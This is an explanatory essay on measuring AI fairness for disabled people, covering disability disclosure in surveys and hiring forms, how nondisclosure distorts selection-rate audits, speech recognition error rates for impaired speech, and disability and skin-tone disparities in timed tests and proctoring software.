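The bureau received more than 12,000 comments on its full set of survey changes, and most expressed concern about the disability questions. The disability rights organisation DREDF reported in *Update on the Census Bureau's Counting of People with Disabilities* that over 90% of the comments not based on a template opposed the change. In February 2024 the bureau announced in *Next Steps on the American Community Survey Disability Questions* (2024) that it would keep the current questions for 2025. Its director extended the commitment to 2026 after a meeting with disability organisations that September, according to Disability Scoop's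 *Census Hits Pause On Revising Disability Questions* (2024).

The longer-term question is still open, and the Census Bureau has until the end of March 2028 to send Congress the questions it plans for the survey and the 2030 census. A similar dispute has begun over the National Health Interview Survey, which already uses the Washington Group questions. The government plans to shrink that survey dramatically, according to ABC News' *Americans with disabilities worry about proposed changes to major national health survey* (2026). PBS News' *How proposed cuts to this major national health survey could disadvantage Americans* (2026) reports that some advocates and researchers say the shorter version could classify up to a quarter of wheelchair users and more than a third of blind or deaf people as not disabled.

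### The form that federal contractors had to use

Employers use a different definition, and the people answering may worry about how their answer will affect their job. In the United States, Section 503 of the Rehabilitation Act of 1973 forbids companies with federal contracts to discriminate against disabled people and requires these companies to take active steps to hire and promote them. For more than a decade, contractors had to ask about disability using a standard form, CC-305. The Department of Labor's *Modifications to the Regulations Implementing Section 503 of the Rehabilitation Act* (2026) describes how the form worked under a 2013 rule. Contractors had to invite applicants to fill it in before any job offer and ask employees again every five years. Anyone could choose "I do not want to answer". Contractors then compared the share of disabled people in each group of jobs with a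 goal of 7%.

Under-disclosure makes this comparison unreliable. If 12% of a company's employees are disabled but only 30% of them say so, the company records 3.6% and seems to miss a goal it has comfortably met. It could raise its figure without hiring anyone, by persuading more disabled employees to disclose on the form.

In July 2025 the department proposed to abolish the form and the goal. It received 651 comments and published a final rule in August 2026 that ended both requirements. The change took effect on September 21, according to the National Organization on Disability's *What Employers Need to Know* (2026).

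The department mainly argued that the form counted as an inquiry, and so broke the Americans with Disabilities Act's ban on asking applicants about disability, even though applicants were free not to answer. Objectors pointed out that a federal appeals court had upheld the 2013 rule in 2014 and that EEOC guidance allowed such invitations to disclose. The department replied that the court had deferred to the agency under a standard that the Supreme Court has since abandoned, and that the guidance is wrong about the law. Contractors no longer have to ask, but they may still do so if they believe the law permits it.

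The American Association of People with Disabilities (2026) condemned the rule, and some commenters had warned that it would conceal discrimination. The department answered that discrimination remains illegal and that contractors can look for barriers without knowing who is disabled.

In July 2026 the EEOC proposed to end the EEO-1 reports, in which larger employers give the race and sex of their staff, so those data are also at risk. But the department's case against CC-305 rests on a restriction specific to questions about disability.

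### How many people disclose

CC-305 did not produce a national disclosure rate, because contractors kept the answers and the department saw them only when it reviewed a particular company. An employer can estimate its own rate by comparing its records with a population survey, but the result depends on the survey's definition of disability. Suppose 5% of a company's employees, all aged 40 to 64, say they are disabled. In the census field test, 12.4% of people in that age group were disabled under the current questions, 7.4% under the proposed questions with the recommended cut-off, and 34.4% with the broader one. The company's estimated disclosure rate would therefore be 40%, 68% or 15%. These estimates are rough, because people in work are less often disabled than others their age, while the form covers conditions that the survey leaves out.

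People with obvious and non-obvious disabilities face different choices about disclosure. A disabled commenter on the Section 503 proposal said that many employees with non-obvious disabilities, including him, often kept quiet because of stigma or because they did not trust the process to change anything. A second commenter, who had worked on contractors' compliance, said that people with obvious disabilities often felt they had no real choice but to disclose, while some with non-obvious ones disclosed only because they feared that silence would look dishonest.

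These individual accounts do not establish a rate for either group. If the pattern is common, though, employers' records will overrepresent people with visible disabilities. A model could then treat wheelchair users well and people with dyslexia badly, and the audit would miss the difference because most people like Petr would be in the comparison group.

### Reasons for silence

Job applicants have a good reason not to disclose a disability. In the field experiment that Trewin cites, reported in *The Disability Employment Puzzle* (Ameri, Schur and colleagues, 2018), applications that disclosed one received 26% fewer positive responses. The researchers applied for 6,016 accounting jobs and disclosed a disability in two-thirds of the cover letters. Because they wrote the applications themselves, differences in ability are unlikely to explain the gap.

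In the working-paper version, Ameri and colleagues find the gap concentrated among experienced applicants and among private companies with fewer than 15 employees, which the Americans with Disabilities Act does not cover. Rutgers University, where some of the researchers work, reported that experienced applicants who disclosed a disability were 34% less likely to get a response than equally experienced applicants who did not. The gap may also depend on occupation, since later applications of the same kind for software and data-entry jobs showed no gap.

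The experiment disclosed disabilities in cover letters, which hiring managers read, whereas contractors had to keep CC-305 answers confidential. Its results show what can happen when the person making the hiring decision knows about a disability. An applicant who doesn't trust the form to stay confidential may expect the same treatment, and experienced applicants have the most reason not to disclose if they have the most to lose.

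The lawsuit against ACT, the company behind one of the two main American college admissions tests, concerns disability information that did reach decision-makers. The *Settlement Agreement and Proposed Consent Decree* (2020) describes two ways ACT learned about students' disabilities. One was a registration question about whether the student had a disability that would require special provisions from a college. The other was a programme for students whose disability required testing arrangements that ordinary test centres could not provide. Students could skip the question, but those who needed the arrangements had to disclose a disability to get them.

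In a class action filed in August 2018, students alleged that ACT included this information in the score reports it sent to colleges, and that an ACT recruitment service let colleges search for students by disability status and type. The lead plaintiff, Halie Bloom, has attention deficit hyperactivity disorder and a reading disability, and Education Week (2018) reported that her score reports mentioned a "learning or cognitive disability". Bloom is open about being disabled but objected to colleges learning of it in ACT's words. "It wasn't my voice being told," she said in the Los Angeles Times' *Testing company ACT flagged students' disabilities to colleges* (2020).

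ACT stopped putting disability information on score reports within weeks of the lawsuit. In 2020 it agreed to pay $16 million and accepted a decree that prohibits the practices, while denying wrongdoing. A judge gave the settlement final approval in April 2021, and the court never ruled on whether ACT had broken the law.

Distrust also affects government surveys, where no job or college place is at stake. Participants at a meeting described in the National Disability Rights Network's *Make It Count* (2026) cited mistrust of government, fear of discrimination and worries about how officials might use the data. They also mentioned inaccessible survey formats, which can exclude people who are willing to answer.

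### What random silence does to the gap

Silence distorts a fairness measure in two quite different ways, depending on whether the people who disclose are typical of disabled people. Suppose a fraction p of applicants is disabled, a fraction s of those disclose it, and the employer records everyone else as not disabled. Let b be the selection rate of non-disabled applicants and d the selection rate of disabled ones. If silence is random, disclosers do as well as other disabled people, so their selection rate is still d. The group recorded as not disabled, however, now includes some disabled people, and its rate is

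$$r=\frac{(1-p)b+p(1-s)d}{1-ps}$$

The numerator adds up the selected people in that group and the denominator is the group's size, both as shares of all applicants. Subtracting d gives the gap that the employer measures:

$$r-d=\frac{1-p}{1-ps}\,(b-d)$$

With p = 0.2 and s = 0.3, the fraction is 0.8/0.94 = 0.85, so the measured gap is 15% smaller than the true one. The fraction cannot fall below 1 − p, which is 0.8 here, even if hardly anyone discloses.

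The loss of data is much more serious, since 70% of disabled applicants are missing from the disabled group. In Trewin's example, only 15 of the 50 disabled applicants would be recorded as disabled. A fair lottery for 20 interview places would leave out all 15 about 74% of the time, compared with 35% for all 50, so an auditor could conclude even less from a shortlist with no recorded disabled applicants.

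Nothing in the formula is specific to disability. It applies equally to religion or any other attribute that people can keep to themselves.

### How selective silence can reverse the result

The error can be far larger if disclosers differ from people who stay silent. Take 1,000 applicants, of whom 200 are disabled:

| | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not disabled | 800 | 80 | 10% |
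| Disabled, disclosed | 60 | 6 | 10% |
| Disabled, did not disclose | 140 | 6 | 4.3% |

The employer actually selected 6% of disabled applicants (12 of 200) and 10% of non-disabled applicants, so the selection-rate ratio is 0.60, well below the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.80. The records show that it selected 10% of the applicants recorded as disabled (6 of 60) and 9.1% of the others (86 of 940). That gives a ratio of 1.09, which would suggest that the process slightly favours disabled people.

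This could happen if disclosure leads to a reasonable adjustment. The 60 people who disclose might take an accessible version of a test and do as well as anyone else, while the 140 who don't disclose take the standard version and do badly. The numbers could also be due to chance. If disclosure had nothing to do with selection, at least six of the 12 people selected would be disclosers about 11% of the time.

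Nondisclosure can also make the process look worse than it is. Suppose experienced applicants hide their disabilities, as the results of Ameri and colleagues give them reason to, so that the employer selects only 2 of the 60 disclosers but 10 of the 140 disabled applicants who don't disclose. The recorded ratio is then 0.35, although the true ratio is still 0.60.

Leaving out everyone who declines to answer does not solve the problem. If the 140 silent people in the table all chose "I do not want to answer" and the auditor dropped them, the two remaining groups would each have a selection rate of 10% and the ratio would be exactly 1. (A language model that screens candidates may also treat the refusal itself as information about them.)

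Knowing how many disabled people are missing from the records helps, but it may not be enough to determine whether a selection process passes the four-fifths rule. Suppose an auditor learns from a separate survey that 140 of the 940 applicants recorded as not disabled are in fact disabled. If the employer selected nine of those 140, the true ratio of selection rates is 0.78 and the process fails. If it selected ten, the ratio is 0.84 and the process passes.

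### Anonymous surveys

One way to learn more is to survey people anonymously. An employer doesn't need to link anyone's disability to their result. It can survey all applicants, then separately survey those it selected, and compare the two shares. If p is the disabled share of applicants and q the disabled share of the people selected, the selection-rate ratio is

$$\frac{q/(1-q)}{p/(1-p)}$$

In the example p is 0.2 and q is 12/92, or about 0.13. The formula gives 0.15/0.25 = 0.60, the true ratio.

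The Department of Labor rejected a commenter's suggestion to collect the data anonymously because it considers an anonymous question to be an inquiry too, doubts that employers could guarantee anonymity in small applicant pools, and expects duplicate or inaccurate answers. The objection about anonymity is strong for a shortlist of 20, where a manager might easily guess who the one disabled person is, but weaker for a large employer that combines many vacancies. People would also have to be willing to answer honestly, and in similar proportions before and after selection. If selected applicants are more wary than the rest, q will be too low and the process will look worse than it is.

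Randomised response, a technique that survey statisticians have used since the 1960s, offers stronger protection. In one version, each person tosses a coin in private and answers truthfully if it lands heads. If it lands tails, they toss again and answer yes for heads and no for tails. A yes reveals little about any one person, but the statistician can still estimate the total, because the expected share of yes answers is a quarter plus half the true share. However, the coin tosses make the estimate less precise. For the 92 people selected in the example, the tosses alone add a margin of error of about 18 percentage points either way. The estimate of q could be anywhere from zero to about 31%, which is too imprecise to be useful for a single round of hiring.

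### Volunteer panels

An auditor could instead recruit disabled people who are willing to describe their disability, pay them to take the employer's test, and compare their results with those of non-disabled volunteers with similar knowledge. None of them is applying for the job, so disclosure is less risky for them. The auditor can also ask about details that ordinary forms omit, such as which screen reader someone uses or whether their condition varies from week to week. The auditor can recruit 30 people who use magnifiers, whereas an ordinary applicant pool might contain two.

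However, people who volunteer for a panel have also chosen to disclose. They may be more confident with technology or more comfortable talking about disability than applicants who stay silent, and a larger panel would not correct for that. They may also take a test differently when no job depends on it. A panel is therefore more useful for finding out whether a test disadvantages certain users than for estimating how many real applicants it has harmed.

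### Labels held by someone else

Another option is to keep the labels away from the employer. Applicants give their disability status to an independent body, the employer sends that body its decisions listed by code number, and the body reports only the selection rates. Secure multiparty computation, a cryptographic method, lets the two sides calculate these rates jointly without either seeing the other's data. This links labels directly to outcomes, which anonymous surveys cannot do, without showing any hiring manager an individual answer.

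The ACT case shows the risk of relying on an intermediary. ACT stood between students and colleges, and the plaintiffs complained that it passed on information they had given it for another purpose. Encryption offers better protection than a promise, but published results can still reveal private information. If only one applicant uses a braille display, a selection rate of zero for braille users reveals that this person was not selected. The independent body would have to suppress results for such small groups, which may be the ones an auditor most needs to check.

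Encryption also can't correct a false answer. Petr would still answer no if he does not consider himself disabled, and so would anyone who doubts the operators' claims about the system's security.

### Inferring disability from data

An analyst can avoid asking people by training a second model to infer who is disabled from features such as response times, font settings or gaps in employment. For disability, this tends to produce many false labels. Suppose the model correctly flags 80% of disabled people and wrongly flags 10% of everyone else. In Trewin's pool, it would flag 40 of the 50 disabled applicants and 95 of the 950 others, so 70% of the people it labelled disabled would not be disabled.

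The labels can also be circular. If the analyst infers disability from slow answers and the hiring model penalises slow answers, the group labelled disabled will have a low selection rate even if nobody in it is disabled. A disabled person who answers quickly is counted in the comparison group.

Guessing who is disabled, even accurately, would override people's choice not to disclose their disability. It would also give the employer a tool that a manager could use to identify and reject disabled applicants.

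### Checking without labels

The Department of Labor suggests looking for barriers directly, which does not require asking people whether they are disabled. A contractor can remove nonessential job requirements, check that its application system works with screen readers and speech recognition, and review how it has responded to requests for reasonable adjustments.

Such a review depends on someone recognising a barrier. An employer can confirm that screen readers work with every page of its application form and still not know that its model ranks screen-reader users lower because they take longer to finish.

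## Speech recognition: how much disabled people differ from one another

Speech researchers can measure differences between disabled people that don't show up on employers' forms. They recruit people with a known diagnosis, record them, run the recordings through a speech recogniser and count the mistakes for each speaker. Their results quantify Trewin's claim that these differences are large. Fairness is also simpler to define here than in hiring. There are no interview places to share out, so the system should work about equally well for everyone.

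### Word error rate

The usual measure is the word error rate. A person writes down what the speaker said, and a program finds the fewest changes that turn this reference into the system's transcript. Let N be the number of words in the reference, S the number the system replaced with other words, D the number it left out and I the number it added. Then

$$\text{word error rate}=\frac{S+D+I}{N}$$

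*The Interspeech 2025 Speech Accessibility Project Challenge* (Zheng, Phukon and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a speaker who says "how do you spell exercise". One system produced "how do you feel exercise", which gets one word out of five wrong, an error rate of 20%. Another produced "how to spell exercise", which replaces one word and omits another, an error rate of 40%. A reader can still tell what the speaker wanted from the second transcript, despite its higher error rate.

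Added words can push the word error rate above 100%, so many researchers cap it there. Some use a character error rate, which counts wrong characters instead of wrong words. It tends to be lower than the word error rate, and the two are not directly comparable.

### Dysarthria

Dysarthria is slurred, slow or weak speech that occurs when a neurological condition affects control of the muscles used for speaking. Alsayegh and Masood (2025), in *Benchmarking Commercial Speech Recognition and Multimodal Large Language Models on Dysarthric Speech*, tested eight commercial systems on recordings of eight people, five with cerebral palsy and three with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS). They ran the tests in September 2025 without adapting any system to the speakers. On typical speech, current systems get fewer than 5% of words wrong. Two of the more accurate systems had these word error rates for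 each speaker:

| Severity of dysarthria | AssemblyAI | Whisper |
|---|---|---|
| Mild (two speakers) | 1.7%, 1.7% | 1.6%, 1.6% |
| Moderate (two speakers) | 10.5%, 27.5% | 13.5%, 22.8% |
| Severe (four speakers) | 36.3%, 48.1%, 56.1%, 64.8% | 41.0%, 53.8%, 49.0%, 69.9% |

The mildly affected speakers could use either system much as anyone else does. For the severe group, all eight systems had average error rates above 51%. Within that group, error rates averaged across the systems ranged from 49% for one man to 78% for another. These figures show how far people can differ, but they come from too few speakers to show what is typical of cerebral palsy or ALS.

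Error rates also depend on the task. In *Robust Cross-Etiology and Speaker-Independent Dysarthric Speech Recognition* (2025), the error rate for highly affected speakers was 7.9% on commands to a digital assistant and 30.5% on spontaneous speech, so someone in this group might be able to switch on the lights by voice but not dictate a letter.

### Deaf speech, stuttering and speech after a stroke

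In *Deaf and Hard of Hearing Access to Intelligent Personal Assistants*, DeVries, Okosi and colleagues (2026) asked 20 deaf and hard-of-hearing people to give spoken commands to Amazon's Alexa. Alexa made no errors for ten of them. For two others, it got every word wrong and often did not respond to the word that activates it. The remaining eight had error rates between 0.6% and 31%. One participant had always avoided voice-activated devices and was surprised by how well this one worked. Another had worked with hearing colleagues who understood their speech, but Alexa could not recognize it.

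These participants used speech or were interested in using it with a voice assistant, and the commands were short, so the results may be better than they would be for deaf speakers in general. DeVries and colleagues note that a person's speech often depends on how much hearing they have lost and when they lost it. Martin, who lost most of his hearing at 58, would probably have few problems with Alexa, but he would have the same disability label on a form as someone Alexa could not understand at all.

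For people who stutter, the correct transcript depends on what it is for. Someone dictating an article wants the system to leave out repeated sounds and words, while a speech therapist needs to see them. Toyin, Umesh and Aldarmaki (2026), in *What Counts as an Error?*, therefore scored 11 systems against both kinds of transcript. The lowest error rate was 13.9% for the intended words and 17.2% for the words as spoken. The system that did best on the words as spoken came fifth on the intended words, at 27.4%. Among types of stutter, prolonged sounds caused the fewest errors, and repetitions of part of a syllable or of several syllables caused the most.

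*Cripping AI* (2026) describes how some people who stutter avoid difficult words by choosing others. Their recordings may sound fluent as a result, so an auditor could miss the stutter.

A stroke can slur speech and can also cause aphasia, a language disorder that makes it hard to find words or form sentences. In *SONIVA database*, Sanguedolce, Price and colleagues (2026) found that a version of Whisper got 43.6% of words wrong when stroke survivors described pictures. In *AS-ASR* (2025), which used a different set of recordings of people with aphasia, the best of five Whisper models had an average error rate of 62.2%.

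Some neurological conditions have little effect on speech recognition. In *Automated analysis of spoken language differentiates multiple system atrophy from Parkinson’s disease*, the error rate was below 15% both for people with Parkinson's and for a comparison group with neither disease, but it was 37.9% for people with multiple system atrophy, a rarer disease that can resemble Parkinson's.

### Variation within a diagnosis compared with gaps by race and gender

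Zheng and colleagues had enough test speakers with Parkinson's and ALS to report an average error rate for each condition and how much individual speakers varied around it. Whisper's error rate averaged 18.5% for people with Parkinson's, with a standard deviation of 19.3 percentage points, and 16.3% for people with ALS, with a standard deviation of 10.3 points. The averages differ by only about two points, much less than the standard deviation within either group.

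One way to compare these differences is to calculate how much of the total variation in error rates a label accounts for. For two groups of equal size, the share is

$$\frac{\Delta^2/4}{\Delta^2/4+s^2}$$

where Δ is the difference between the group averages and s² is the average variance within the groups. For Parkinson's and ALS, Δ is 2.2 points and s² is about 240, so the diagnosis accounts for only 0.5% of the variation.

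Racial gaps can be much larger than this difference. In *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (2020), Allison Koenecke and colleagues at Stanford tested systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft. The average error rate was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. By race and gender, it was 41% for Black men, 30% for Black women, 21% for white men and 17% for white women.

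If people of the same race varied as much as those in the Parkinson's and ALS groups, the 16-point racial gap would account for about 21% of the variation. The gender gap would account for about 11% among Black speakers but less than 2% among white speakers. These comparisons are rough, because the recordings and systems differed and the variation within each race is assumed. Still, race predicted a speaker's error rate considerably better than whether the speaker had Parkinson's or ALS.

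Race is not a uniform category either. Koenecke and colleagues found far more errors for Black speakers in Princeville, a small town in North Carolina, than for those in Rochester, New York, and linked the errors to features of African American English. Comparing two diagnoses is also different from comparing disabled and non-disabled people. An auditor who put everyone with dysarthria in one group would probably find a large gap between that group and everyone else. But the group's average error rate would not show how well the system works for a mildly affected speaker, who needs no special help, or a severely affected one, who may be unable to use it.

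Severity predicts recognition errors much better than diagnosis does, but it is harder to record. It can change over time, and for speech it largely means how hard someone is to understand, which is close to what the auditor is trying to measure.

### What more training data can achieve

After researchers found that face-analysis systems made many more errors for Black women than for white men, IBM rebalanced its training data and, according to Trewin, cut the disparity roughly tenfold. Sex and a few skin-colour categories make a small number of groups, and a developer can collect many photographs for each. Speech data is harder to balance across impairments. Five neurological conditions at four levels of severity make 20 groups, without counting deaf speech or stuttering, and people within one group can still sound very different.

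Until recently, researchers also had very little data. Between 2008 and 2023, the largest public English collection suitable for repeatable tests on dysarthric speech had 22 hours of recordings from 16 people. Companies were building larger collections of their own. By 2021, Google's Project Euphonia had collected more than a million recordings from over 1,000 people with impaired speech.

The Speech Accessibility Project, led by the University of Illinois, shares its recordings with outside researchers. For its 2025 competition it supplied 415 hours of speech from 524 people with Parkinson's, ALS, cerebral palsy, Down syndrome or a stroke. On the final test, which used speakers and sentences that were not in the training data, Whisper had an error rate of 17.8% without any extra training. The winning team reduced this to 8.1%, so the benefits extended to new speakers.

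However, recognition improved more for people with ALS than for people with Parkinson's, who supplied 73% of the training speech by duration because the project had at first recruited only them. The five best systems reduced the average error rate by 56% for ALS, from 16.9% to 7.4%, and by 41% for Parkinson's, from 17.1% to 10.1%. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the ALS speakers in the test may have varied less. The test had only 50 speakers in total, so this comparison is tentative, but it suggests that the amount of data a group needs depends partly on how much its members differ.

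The Speech Accessibility Project gave its second competition, in 2026, a larger collection with a more even balance between conditions. Nguyen, Dinh and Phan (2026), in *Fine-Tuning a Transducer for Impaired Speech*, describe an entry that used about 950 hours of speech from more than 1,100 people. They fine-tuned an existing recogniser, which means that they continued its training on the new recordings. To find out what it had learned, they separated speakers and sentences that were in the training data from those that were not:

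| Speaker and sentence | Character error rate before | Character error rate after |
|---|---|---|
| Known speaker, known sentence | 13.9% | 1.5% |
| Known speaker, new sentence | 9.3% | 5.0% |
| New speaker, known sentence | 16.2% | 2.6% |
| New speaker, new sentence | 9.9% | 6.4% |

On new sentences, fine-tuning removed 46% of the errors for known speakers and 35% for new speakers. The gains were much larger on sentences from the training data, so a test that reuses those sentences can make a system seem much better than it would be in ordinary conversation.

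Nguyen and colleagues also divided the new speakers into four groups by how many errors Whisper made for them. On new sentences, fine-tuning on more data removed 20% of the errors in the easiest group and 41% in the hardest. After fine-tuning, the character error rate in the hardest group was still 30.6%, down from 51.9%, compared with 1.9% in the easiest.

### Models for one person or one condition

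Another approach is to train a model on one person's speech. Jordan Green and colleagues (2021) did this for 432 people in Project Euphonia, each of whom had recorded at least 300 short phrases. The median word error rate was 31% with a general model and 4.6% with the personal models, which were also more accurate than human transcribers.

Personal models can help even when few people understand the speaker. In *Tailored automatic speech recognition in global aphasia with dysarthria*, a 34-year-old woman who had a stroke 15 years earlier made 1,120 recordings from a vocabulary of 13 words. The resulting model identified the right word 73% of the time, while rehabilitation professionals who knew her averaged 57%. Thirteen words are too few for a conversation, but they could be enough to ask for something or call for help.

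Building a speech recognition model for one person no longer requires a large team. *DIY Customized Speech Recognition for a Person with Speech Disabilities* (2026) describes how a researcher with a speech disorder built one for his own European Portuguese speech on a single consumer computer, without sending recordings to an outside server.

Personal models avoid the problem of defining groups, because each model learns from its user's own recordings. Making those recordings can be tiring, though, for someone who finds speaking difficult. DeVries and colleagues decided not to test commercial products of this kind because participants would have needed hours to train them. A personal model on someone's phone also doesn't help if an employer's interview platform or a bank's telephone line uses a different model.

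An organisation could instead offer a model for each condition or level of severity. This might help because, in one set of tests in *Aligning ASR Evaluation with Human and LLM Judgments* (2025), Whisper worked better for mildly affected speakers, while a model fine-tuned on dysarthric speech worked better for severely affected speakers. Using either model for everyone would make results worse for some people.

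### Choosing a model without exposing a disability

To send someone to a specialised model, an organisation has to know that they need it. It can ask, but some people will not want to disclose a disability. It can also try to infer the disability from a speaker's voice, which is becoming technically feasible. Sanguedolce and colleagues trained a classifier on features such as pitch, loudness and pauses. In a test on new speakers, it correctly identified 55 of 57 stroke survivors and 10 of 11 people who had not had a stroke.

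The comparison group is so small that the rate of false alarms is very uncertain. If few callers to a telephone service have had a stroke, most of the callers the classifier flags might not have had one. The same problem can arise when an employer infers disability from response times. Sending wrongly flagged callers to the wrong model might cause some transcription errors. Recording them as stroke survivors could cause more serious harm, as could correctly identifying someone who had chosen not to tell anyone about their stroke.

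Trewin, Basson and colleagues (2019), in *Considerations for AI Fairness for People with Disabilities*, call attempts to infer disability "an ethical minefield". They distinguish between detecting a stutter to choose a more accurate recogniser, which may be acceptable, and using the same detector to evaluate a job applicant, which could be discriminatory and possibly illegal. They recommend that a system show users what it has inferred and let them opt out or challenge a mistake.

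A service could avoid the inference by letting every user try several models and keep the one that works best, without asking why. It could also let anyone type instead of speaking. Neither option requires a disability label, but a stored model preference could become a proxy for disability if the organisation used it for other decisions.

A developer can also train a specialised model for a particular gender or accent, and choosing that model automatically would raise similar questions about consent. The risks are usually different for disability, because inferring it may reveal a medical condition that the speaker has kept private.

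### The complaint against Intuit and HireVue

In March 2025 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) filed a complaint about an automated video interview on behalf of a woman it calls D.K. According to the ACLU's *Complaint of Discrimination* (2025), she is Deaf and Indigenous and speaks English with a deaf accent. She had worked seasonally for Intuit, a financial software company, for several years and received good feedback and bonuses. Public Justice, a legal advocacy organisation, says her supervisor encouraged her to apply for a seasonal manager job in spring 2024. Intuit required an interview on a platform made by HireVue.

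The complaint describes two problems with speech recognition. D.K. needed captions to follow the interview, but some of the spoken material had none. The complaint alleges that Intuit refused her request for captions written by a person, according to the law firm Proskauer in *Another Legal Challenge to an AI Interviewing Tool*. The ACLU also argues that HireVue's system was unlikely to transcribe her own speech accurately. Intuit rejected her application, and she received feedback to "practice active listening".

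The complaint alleges discrimination based on both disability and race. According to HR Dive, the ACLU says such systems may misrecognise the English dialects of Indigenous applicants as well as deaf speech. Few employers would have enough Deaf Indigenous applicants to test for a combined effect.

Intuit denied the allegations and said that it provides reasonable accommodations to all applicants, according to ASE's *When AI Discriminates Against Disabled Applicants*. HireVue also rejected the complaint and said that Intuit had not used its AI-based assessment for this interview. If so, errors in the transcript of D.K.'s answers may not have affected an automated score, but they could still have misled anyone who read the transcript. The dispute over captions would remain whether or not Intuit used the assessment.

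The ACLU filed the charges with the Colorado Civil Rights Division and the EEOC, as the law firm Fisher Phillips explains in *AI Screening Systems Face Fresh Scrutiny*. No decision from either agency appears to be public as of December 2026. The law bars the EEOC from publishing charges while it investigates them, so the case may have progressed without the public knowing.

To find out whether the system transcribed D.K.'s answers correctly, an investigator would need to compare the recording of her interview with the system's transcript. An average error rate for deaf speakers would not be enough, because individual results can differ widely. In the test by DeVries and colleagues, half of the participants had no errors and two had nothing but errors.

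## Timed tests and monitored exams: how adaptation changes the data

Employers and colleges often judge skill or honesty by how long someone takes to answer a question, where they look or how they type. These measurements also depend on how a person has adapted to a disability. A speech researcher can check a transcript against what the speaker said, but these measurements have no such reference.

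### How an adaptation gets into the data

Four applicants could have the same impairment recorded on a form and still produce different data when they take an employer's online test. Nadia, an imaginary applicant who is blind, listens to the questions through a screen reader and navigates with keyboard commands, so the employer's log contains long pauses and no mouse movements. A second applicant, who has little useful sight, might enlarge the text and scroll across it, which produces a lot of movement on the page. A third might have a helper read the questions, which puts a second voice in the room. A fourth might dictate answers, so that whole sentences appear without keystrokes.

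The same person's data also change over time. Nadia gets faster with practice, but slows down towards the end of a long test or on a borrowed computer with an unfamiliar screen reader. Joan, the applicant with multiple sclerosis, uses a magnifier only when her vision blurs. A correction worked out for either of them could soon be out of date.

If a person adapts well to a disability, it may not show up in the data. Petr, who has mild dyslexia, prepares for a meeting by reading the documents twice the evening before. His summary is as good as anyone's, and his employer's records include the summary but not the preparation. An auditor who looked at his work would find no disadvantage. It would show up only on a timed test that didn't allow him the extra preparation.

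### Speed scores and extra time

Trewin gives no measurements of how much assistive technology slows people down, so the numbers here are invented. The time a log records has two parts:

$$T = t + c$$

T is the observed time, t is the time the person needs for the task itself, and c is the time the interface adds. Suppose a test has 40 questions worth two marks each, plus up to 20 marks for speed. Anyone who finishes within 40 minutes gets all 20 speed marks, and slower test-takers lose one mark for every two minutes over. Nadia's screen reader adds 45 seconds per question. Ben, who is sighted, knows less than Nadia and thinks more slowly.

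| | Nadia | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 38 | 34 |
| Task time (minutes) | 44 | 50 |
| Interface time (minutes) | 30 | 2 |
| Observed time (minutes) | 74 | 52 |
| Marks for answers | 76 | 68 |
| Marks for speed | 3 | 14 |
| Total | 79 | 82 |

Ben comes out ahead. The employer sees only the observed time, and 74 minutes could equally come from someone who spent 72 minutes thinking and two using the interface.

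Extra time, a common reasonable adjustment, solves this problem in some tests. Suppose the test has a 60-minute limit and no marks for speed. Nadia spends 1.85 minutes on each question, so she reaches only 32 of the 40 questions. If she gets 30 right, she scores 60 to Ben's 68. With 50% more time, she finishes and scores 76.

Extending the deadline does nothing for her on the test with speed marks, because the log still shows 74 minutes. The employer could divide her time by 1.5 before scoring it, but a single correction does not suit everyone who needs one. Take three people who each need 44 minutes for the task, which would earn 18 speed marks if the interface cost them nothing:

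| Interface time (minutes) | Observed time (minutes) | Speed marks | Speed marks after dividing time by 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48 | 16 | 20 |
| 30 | 74 | 3 | 15.3 |
| 60 | 104 | 0 | 5.3 |

The correction gives the first person too much and the third far too little. The third would also run out of time on the other test, even with the extra 30 minutes.

An employer could estimate how long each applicant spends operating the interface by starting the test with some very easy questions in the same format. This requires no disability label. However, a screen reader that adds 45 seconds to a text question might add three minutes to a diagram, and using it also takes attention away from the question. Unless the job requires speed, it is simpler to stop awarding marks for speed.

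Extra time doesn't help when a system measures something other than speed. Binns and Kirkham, in *How Could Equality and Data Protection Law Shape AI Fairness*, give the example of software that analyses an interviewee's face. A longer interview would not help a candidate with facial paralysis. HireVue once said that facial actions could account for 29% of a person's employability score, but it dropped the analysis after an outside audit.

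### Software that watches for cheating

Many colleges and testing companies monitor online exams through the student's webcam, microphone and computer. The software may track eye movements, check that exactly one face is in view and log which programs are running. It flags anything unusual, and a human supervisor, called a proctor, may watch live or review the recording.

For *Surveillance and Disability in Online Proctored Exams*, Kwapisz, Ackerman and colleagues (2025) interviewed 16 American students with official adjustments for tests about their experiences of monitoring. One student leans towards the screen and uses a magnifier to read, which triggered so many flags that a live proctor ended her exam midway. When she explained, the proctor said that flagging her was the procedure. She retook the exam with another proctor, who flagged her less often. Monitoring also flagged a student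 for moving out of view and for stimming, the repeated movements or sounds that some autistic people and others make.

Several students tried to avoid flags by sitting rigidly, staring at the screen or explaining their movements aloud in case someone was listening. Seven said that anxiety or the effort of controlling their behaviour made it harder to concentrate. The software would record nothing unusual about a student who kept still for two hours, even if the effort lowered their exam mark. A count of flags can therefore understate the harm.

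Extra time can make the problem worse because flags add up over a longer exam. Suppose a student's usual movements trigger six flags an hour and the system ends an exam after eight. The student would finish a one-hour exam with six flags but reach the limit before the end of a 90-minute one. The student with the magnifier told Kwapisz and colleagues that she rushed her exams partly to keep the number of flags down.

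The interviews show how these problems arise but cannot show how common they are. The Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, says disabled students are more likely to be flagged, according to Government Technology. Its report describes a woman taking the LSAT, the American law school admission test, whose remote proctor refused to let her use the toilet. Flag rates by type of disability do not appear to be public.

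### Flag rates by skin tone

Researchers do have such rates for skin tone. In *Racial, skin tone, and sex disparities in automated proctoring software*, Yoder-Himes and colleagues (2022) examined reports from Respondus Monitor, a widely used program, on 357 students at the University of Louisville in 2020. They sorted the students into three groups using photographs the software had taken.

| Skin tone | Flags per exam | Share of exam with face detected |
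|---|---|---|
| Darker | 6.07 | 78% |
| Medium | 1.91 | 87% |
| Lighter | 1.19 | 92% |

Men and women did not differ on most measures, but women with darker skin fared worst on many. The researchers also watched 298 of the recordings and found no significant difference in cheating by skin tone, race or sex. They noticed possible cheating in 12, eight of which the software had rated low priority for review. *The Rise of Artificial Intelligence in Educational Measurement* (2024) reports that there is little peer-reviewed evidence on how well remote proctoring detects cheating.

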